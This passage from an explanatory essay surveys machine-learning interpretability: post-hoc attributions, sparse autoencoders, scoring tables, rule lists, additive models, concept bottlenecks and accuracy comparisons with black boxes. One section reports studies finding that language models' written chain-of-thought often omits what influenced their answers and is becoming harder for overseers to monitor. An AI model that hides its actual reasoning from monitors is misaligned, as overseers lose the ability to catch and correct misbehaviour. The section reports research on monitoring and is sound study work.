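Post-hoc explanations have nevertheless helped people find real faults. For example, heatmaps led DeGrave and colleagues to suspect that the COVID-19 networks were using the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. When the team swapped these letters between images, the networks' scores changed.

They only needed the heatmap to give them a suspicion they could check by altering the image, which is the kind of direct test Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. It didn't have to provide a complete or stable ranking of every pixel. A heatmap that highlights only the lungs is much weaker evidence, because it can't show that a network uses no shortcuts.

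Attributions to single inputs also work poorly when inputs act together. Suppose a model adds a penalty of one point only if an applicant has both high debts and a low income. Neither fact adds anything alone, so each should have an attribution of zero, but the two attributions should also add up to one. Attributing the point to the pair as a group solves the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2025) proves that for some models with such combinations, attributions to single inputs must be wrong, but attributions to suitable groups can be correct.

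Their own method builds the explanation into the model instead of adding it afterwards. It selects up to 20 groups of inputs, uses an existing network to make a prediction from each group, and takes a weighted sum of these predictions. They used it to check whether an image classifier relied on objects or backgrounds, and to study galaxy formation. The method gives the exact contribution of each group, but it doesn't explain how the network turns a group into a prediction.

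### Inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network through its internal workings. Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary of recurring patterns and rebuilds each list from a few of them:

ĥ = Wz + b

Here ĥ is the rebuilt list, each column of W is a pattern, z gives the amount of each pattern (mostly zero), and b is a constant. Researchers try to identify what a pattern represents, such as a mention of debt, by looking at cases where it is strong. They can then remove the pattern and see whether the output changes. This tests what the network computes more directly than an attribution does.

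Two leading interpretability groups no longer mainly aim to explain a network in full. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both teams mostly study large language models, and a small credit-scoring network might be easier to analyse. But a bank that uses a large language model can't expect a complete explanation of the model's decisions in the near future.

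### Reasoning that language models write out

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text can affect the answer, because the model generates each word based on the words before it. But much of the computation happens in the model's activations and never appears in the text. For example, a model influenced by a loan applicant's postcode could write plausible reasoning that mentions only her debts.

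In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions to measure how often a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, but their written reasoning may be a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

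OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two likely causes of written reasoning becoming less revealing. One is how well a model can solve problems without written reasoning, which improves as models get better at predicting text. The other is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, which reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures but expects written reasoning to become less revealing as models grow more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

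These studies are mainly about catching AI agents that misbehave, and incomplete reasoning can still expose a bad plan. But a refused applicant should be given the reasons that affected the decision. The bank could check the stated reasons by, for example, changing only her postcode and rerunning the model several times, though this would test only the factors the bank thought of.

### Explanations on unfamiliar data

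Explanations can also change or fail when the data shift. SHAP values depend on the average prediction, so they can change even if the model and the applicant stay the same. If a recession raised the average predicted risk from 10% to 18%, the SHAP values for an applicant with a predicted risk of 25% would add up to 7 percentage points instead of 15.

Tools for studying a network's internal patterns can lose accuracy for a different reason. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, show that unfamiliar data, such as text in another language, can make a network's activations vary in different directions from before. A dictionary learned from the old data may not cover the new directions. They measure the mismatch as

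gap = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖

where each Π stands for a set of directions, the first for those the network uses on the new data and the second for those the dictionary covers. In the simplest case, the activations vary along a single direction. If that direction turns by 30 degrees, the dictionary misses sin²(30°), or 25%, of the activity.

Their repair rotates the dictionary to match the new directions and then adjusts its patterns to fit the new activations. It needs data from the new setting but no labels. In tests on several language models, it matched or beat every alternative that involved further training, including full retraining on the new data. The same inputs still activate the same patterns after the repair, but Lim and colleagues caution that a pattern's meaning may have changed. Someone would therefore have to check the names researchers had given the patterns.

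A network's internal patterns would be even more useful if they could predict how it will behave after the data shift. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that this was possible for 270 small networks that classified strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required the brackets to be properly nested. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but is badly nested.

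Attention patterns show how strongly a network draws on each symbol. In some networks, they picked out the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. The researchers looked for these patterns using only familiar strings, and networks that had them usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. But removing the parts of the network that produced these patterns sometimes strengthened its use of the nesting rule, so the patterns could predict the behaviour without causing it.

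The two pneumonia models presented the same difficulty, since they had equal test scores but relied on different parts of the X-ray. In principle, an internal pattern could show which one had learned to use the portable machine's mark. But Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance and could confirm the link between pattern and rule across hundreds of networks. A hospital with a single pneumonia model has no such collection of networks. For now, it would probably learn more by covering the mark and running the model again.

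## Models built to be interpretable

A developer can avoid post-hoc explanations by using an interpretable model, which is a model whose computation a person can read. The lender's points table in the earlier example is one. The points the applicant lost for her debts are part of the calculation, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

### Scoring tables

Experts have made scoring tables by hand since at least 1928, when a table by the criminologist Ernest Burgess gave parolees points for being a "ne'er do well". Doctors have since written hundreds. Algorithms can now use data to choose the points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of a table that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. People get one point for having at least two prior arrests and another if the number is above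 a higher cutoff. They also get one point for any arrest under a local ordinance, get one for being 18 to 24 at release, and lose one for being 40 or over.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The risks follow the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. A 23-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0 and has a risk of 26.9%.

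To build the table, the algorithm searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise

average loss + λ × number of inputs that receive points

where λ is the price of each extra line in the table. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is quicker but tends to give less accurate tables. The exact search is much harder, although newer algorithms can finish it, or come close, within minutes for a moderate number of inputs. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to do the same job by hand.

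### Sparse trees and rule lists

A decision tree classifies cases using a series of yes-or-no questions. Standard software picks the best first question, then the best follow-up for each answer, without revising earlier choices. This can fail when questions are useful only in combination. Suppose patients do badly if they take exactly one of two drugs and well otherwise, and equal numbers take both drugs, neither, only the first, and only the second. Knowing whether a patient takes one particular drug doesn't help predict the outcome, so the software may choose an irrelevant first question, even though a tree that uses both drugs would classify every patient correctly.

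Methods for optimal sparse trees consider the whole tree at once and minimise

error rate + λ × number of leaves

where the leaves are the tree's end points. If λ is 0.01, a tree with 5 leaves and a 20% error rate scores 0.25, and one with 12 leaves and a 15% error rate scores 0.27. The method prefers the smaller tree, because each extra leaf has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point.

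A rule list is a tree with a single branch. Rudin describes one that the CORELS algorithm learned from court records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, its rates of true and false positives were similar to those of COMPAS. COMPAS is a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors, and American courts consult it when deciding on bail and parole. Anyone can see that the rule list treats young men differently from young women and can argue that it shouldn't. But like COMPAS, it predicts arrests, which are a proxy label for crimes.

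### Additive models

An additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here β₀ is a baseline and each f is a curve learned from the data. Suppose a lender's baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of default. An applicant's debts add 0.9, a missed payment adds 0.4 and her income subtracts 0.3. Her total is −1.2, so her risk is 23%. These contributions are exact, and a plot of the debt curve shows how the model treats debt for every applicant. The most widely used version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds each curve from many small decision trees.

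A sum of separate curves can't represent inputs that act together, so many additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs. Time of day, for example, probably affects demand for rental bicycles differently at weekends. In *BAM* (Koike, 2026), adding these terms cut an EBM's typical error in predicting bicycle rentals from 99.8 to 49.4.

Pairs make the model harder to read. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs, each with its own contour map. Koike argues that even the individual maps are often too jagged for an expert to check against what they know. His alternative restricts each one to a single smooth hill or valley. For one passenger on the *Titanic*, a version with three such maps calculated the log-odds of survival as

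−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.920

or a chance of about 13%. Nearly all of this comes from the second map, so a reader who doubts the prediction knows where to look. With 15 maps, the method's error on the bicycle data was 66.0, which is better than an EBM without pairs but worse than one with them.

### Concept bottleneck models

Points and curves are of little use for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then uses them to predict the outcome. For a chest X-ray, a neural network might estimate the chances of a cloudy patch in the lung and of fluid around it, and a weighted sum of these would give the risk of pneumonia. A doctor who sees no fluid can set the chance of fluid to zero and recalculate the risk.

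Training minimises two losses, one for the outcome and one for the concepts, so each case needs a label for every concept. Labelling 12 concepts on 10,000 X-rays requires 120,000 judgements in addition to the diagnoses. The network that detects the concepts remains a black box. It could learn to report fluid whenever it detects the mark left by a portable machine, and the weighted sum would still look sensible.

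Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, which built the language model Steerling-8B. No suitable concept labels existed for the huge collections of text that language models need, so they used software to extract tags from millions of documents and merge them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained another model to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Steerling's score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from an unnamed remainder, which covers whatever the concepts miss. A developer can increase or reduce a concept's influence without retraining the model.

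Guide Labs reports that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The penalty for adding concepts stayed small as the company trained larger models, so it may not grow with scale. But the sum shows only how concepts led to a word, not how the network identified those concepts, and a loan applicant's postcode could still influence the answer through the unnamed remainder.

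### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be a copy of it, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of people, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell which group they are in.

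An explanation may reproduce a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal record are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

This argument is strongest against explanations that approximate the whole model. It is weaker against a counterfactual, which identifies only one particular change that would have reversed the decision, and which the lender can confirm by running the model again.

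Rudin also objects on practical grounds that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is. Judges have to allow for that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. She also objects that long questionnaires lead to mistakes. If clerks enter 130 answers and get 1% of them wrong at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin's most disputed claim is that interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods her team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the models led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data that the team could then correct. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and explain it. One team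 submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between that approach and a black box.

An interpretable model does not help if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin believes COMPAS would be interpretable if its developer published it. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. Companies could still sell a black box, but a court or hospital could see how much accuracy it gained by using one.

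### Why a simple, accurate model might exist

Rudin explains these results using the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well. Suppose the best model is right on 90% of 1,000 test cases. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so 1,000 cases are too few to reliably distinguish it from a model that is right 89% of the time. A huge number of models may fall within that margin. Rudin reasons that if they are varied enough, at least one is probably simple.

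She presents this as a conjecture, and the existence of many good models is not enough to prove it, because a million slightly different neural networks could all be accurate and unreadable. The argument gives developers a reason to look for a simple model, but they can only find out whether one exists for their data by searching.

A large Rashomon set also means that two equally accurate scoring tables may refuse different people. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose the table that makes the most sense to them. A refused applicant might find that choice arbitrary, though she would learn the true reasons for her refusal.

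### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mistake they exposed. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. Neural networks were the most accurate, according to Caruana (2017), a computer scientist at Microsoft. But another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The team judged neural networks unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

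The rule was true of the patients in the data. People with asthma tended to seek help sooner, and because doctors considered them at very high risk, they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Suppose 15% of patients with asthma would have died with ordinary care, but only 5% died with this extra care, compared with 10% of other patients. A model trained on these outcomes would put their risk at 5%, and a hospital that relied on it might send them home.

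*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) returned to the problem with an additive model that included pairs of features. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk, the model's curves showed that it had learned the same false lesson about chest pain and heart disease. The team had missed these two errors in the 1990s because the earlier method produced no rules about either condition, but it believes the neural network had made them too.

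Readers could catch the mistake only if they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, that hospitals already gave these patients extra care, and that the model would help decide who received that care. Someone without the medical knowledge might have mistaken the curve for a discovery. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing treatment could reasonably have kept the curve. A test set would not have revealed the mistake, because the patients in it had received the same extra care.

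The asthma term in an additive model is easy to change, but the right new value is hard to choose. Deleting the term would give patients with asthma the same predicted risk as otherwise similar people, which is probably still too low. The right value can't be estimated from the data, because few patients with asthma went without the extra care, so a doctor would have to estimate it.

A post-hoc explanation of the neural network might also have raised suspicions about asthma. But the additive model consists entirely of its curves and maps, so a doctor who checks them all sees everything it learned.

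### Images, constructed inputs and misreadings

Rudin accepts that deep learning has made image classification much more accurate. For images, she proposes the prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities. To classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow, it might match the head with one training photograph and the throat with another. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from. But a prototype network learns its own measure of similarity. If it matches a patient's X-ray to one showing pneumonia, a doctor may not be able to tell whether it did so because the lungs look alike or because the images came from the same machine.

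A simple final formula can also hide complexity in its inputs. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) presents a model for tables whose prediction is exactly a weighted sum of patterns, each named by a short rule. A neural network computes the patterns, and a separate method writes the rules afterwards. In census data used to predict income, one pattern's rule describes women aged 18 or under who work no more than 24 hours a week, but it covers only 24% of the people who strongly activate the pattern. For a loan decision, a reader would have to check 19 such rules on average.

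People can also misread a simple model. Rudin warns that the weights in a predictive model do not show what causes the outcome. A prisoner can't reduce his chance of arrest by waiting until he is 40 to leave prison, although the scoring table would take a point off his score. Weights can also mislead when inputs are correlated. If bonuses are always about a tenth of salary, a lending formula could give salary a large positive weight and bonus a negative one, and still predict as well as a formula that uses salary alone. A borrower who took the negative weight literally might turn down a bonus.

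### Accuracy compared with black boxes

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared nine interpretable methods for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no outcomes on 216 datasets. EBMs did best on both kinds of task, but their lead was small on yes-or-no outcomes, where most of the other methods performed about equally well. Measurable properties of a dataset, such as how close its relationships were to straight lines, reliably indicated which method would do better for quantities but not for yes-or-no outcomes, where a developer therefore has to try several methods. Optimal sparse trees were much smaller than ordinary trees and almost as accurate, but took about 100 times as long to train.

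How well interpretable models compare with black boxes depends heavily on which interpretable model is used. Elhadri and colleagues compared two of the oldest interpretable models with XGBoost, using the F1 score averaged across classes.

| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
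| Type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

Rudin's claim holds fairly well for credit data, where the inputs are meaningful quantities and logistic regression nearly matches XGBoost, but it fails badly for gesture data, where the inputs are measurements of movement.

Modern additive models can predict more accurately than linear regression and single trees. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) ranked six methods by how accurately they predicted quantities on small datasets. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, had the best average rank at 1.63. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), which is an additive model, came second at about 2.3, ahead of XGBoost at 3.30. Linear regression and single trees had average ranks worse than 4. These ranks do not show how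 large the differences in accuracy were. The team used TabPFN to find which combinations of inputs the EBM should include, so a developer can use a black box to build a readable model and then discard the black box.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new additive model on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at choosing between categories, and performed comparably to the leading black boxes. But the model considers every pair of inputs, so reading all of it could mean studying hundreds of maps.

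Foundation models have raised the standard that interpretable models must meet. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees such as XGBoost. Baesens and colleagues found that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets, though its average lead was small.

A foundation model can also become partly readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last step of such models with a weighted average of past labels:

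prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

where the weights add up to 1. Accuracy on 55 datasets was about the same as that of existing foundation models. A lender could see which past borrowers determined an applicant's score, and might notice that one of them had a wrongly recorded default. The network still chooses the weights, so the lender would not learn why it considered those borrowers similar to her.

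### Interpretable models when the data change

A model with few inputs and smooth curves has less room to learn shortcuts, so it might lose less accuracy when the data change. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their additive model against LightGBM, a leading method that combines decision trees. For each dataset, an algorithm removed a region of cases that were hard to predict from the rest. The team trained both models on the remaining cases, tested them on the removed ones, and compared the fall in R², the share of variation a model explains, on 22 datasets.

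The additive model's R² fell less on 18 of them. For concrete strength, it fell by 0.19, compared with 0.46 for LightGBM. The average difference was 0.247, but two datasets account for more than half of that, and the median was about 0.12. This is good evidence that the additive model has an advantage when it has to fill a gap in its data. However, the advantage may come from smoothness rather than readability. A smooth curve can continue across a gap, while a decision tree tends to repeat the value at the edge. EBMs build their curves from trees, so they may not have this advantage, while a smooth black-box model might. The tests also kept the relation between inputs and outcome the same, so they don't show how additive models perform under concept shift.

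Lukas examined real changes in data over time and argues that simple models hold up better in medicine and finance. He trained a neural network and a logistic regression on intensive care stays from 2008 to 2014 to predict deaths, then tested them on later stays. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Period | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 (training data) | 0.954 | 0.733 |
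| 2015–2016 | 0.740 | 0.716 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.760 | 0.739 |

Lukas emphasises that the network's AUROC fell by 0.194 while logistic regression's rose slightly. But the first row measures how well each model fits patients it has already seen, and a network can memorise many of those. Part of its fall is due to overfitting and would also have appeared on new patients from 2014. Both models improved by about 0.02 between the two later periods, and the network scored higher than logistic regression in both. The network had more information, because it used every numerical input while logistic regression used nine.

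His loan data are somewhat better evidence. From 2011–2012 to 2015–2016, the AUROC of a complex neural network fell by 0.039 from 0.720, and that of a model combining many decision trees fell by 0.020. The AUROC of logistic regression with eight inputs rose by 0.020. Overfitting may again explain some of the falls, but it can't explain the rise. One of the eight inputs was the interest rate, which presumably reflects LendingClub's assessment of each borrower. If the company got better at setting rates, logistic regression would have improved without retraining.

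Lukas also reviewed ten published comparisons from fields where conditions change, and counted eight as wins for simple models. However, he counted a win whenever the simple model's accuracy fell less, even if the complex model still scored higher, as in the intensive-care data. In another of his examples, predicting readmission to hospital within 30 days, the simple score had the higher AUROC (0.68 against 0.65).

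A hospital needs the model that will be more accurate on its future patients, which may not be the one whose accuracy falls less. Lukas's advice addresses this better than his count of wins. He recommends training a transparent model alongside the complex one, testing both on shifted data, and adopting the complex model only if it does better on those data by a margin chosen in advance. In intensive care, the network's lead in the latest period was 0.021, so the choice would depend on whether the hospital thinks that lead justifies giving up a nine-input formula its doctors can read.
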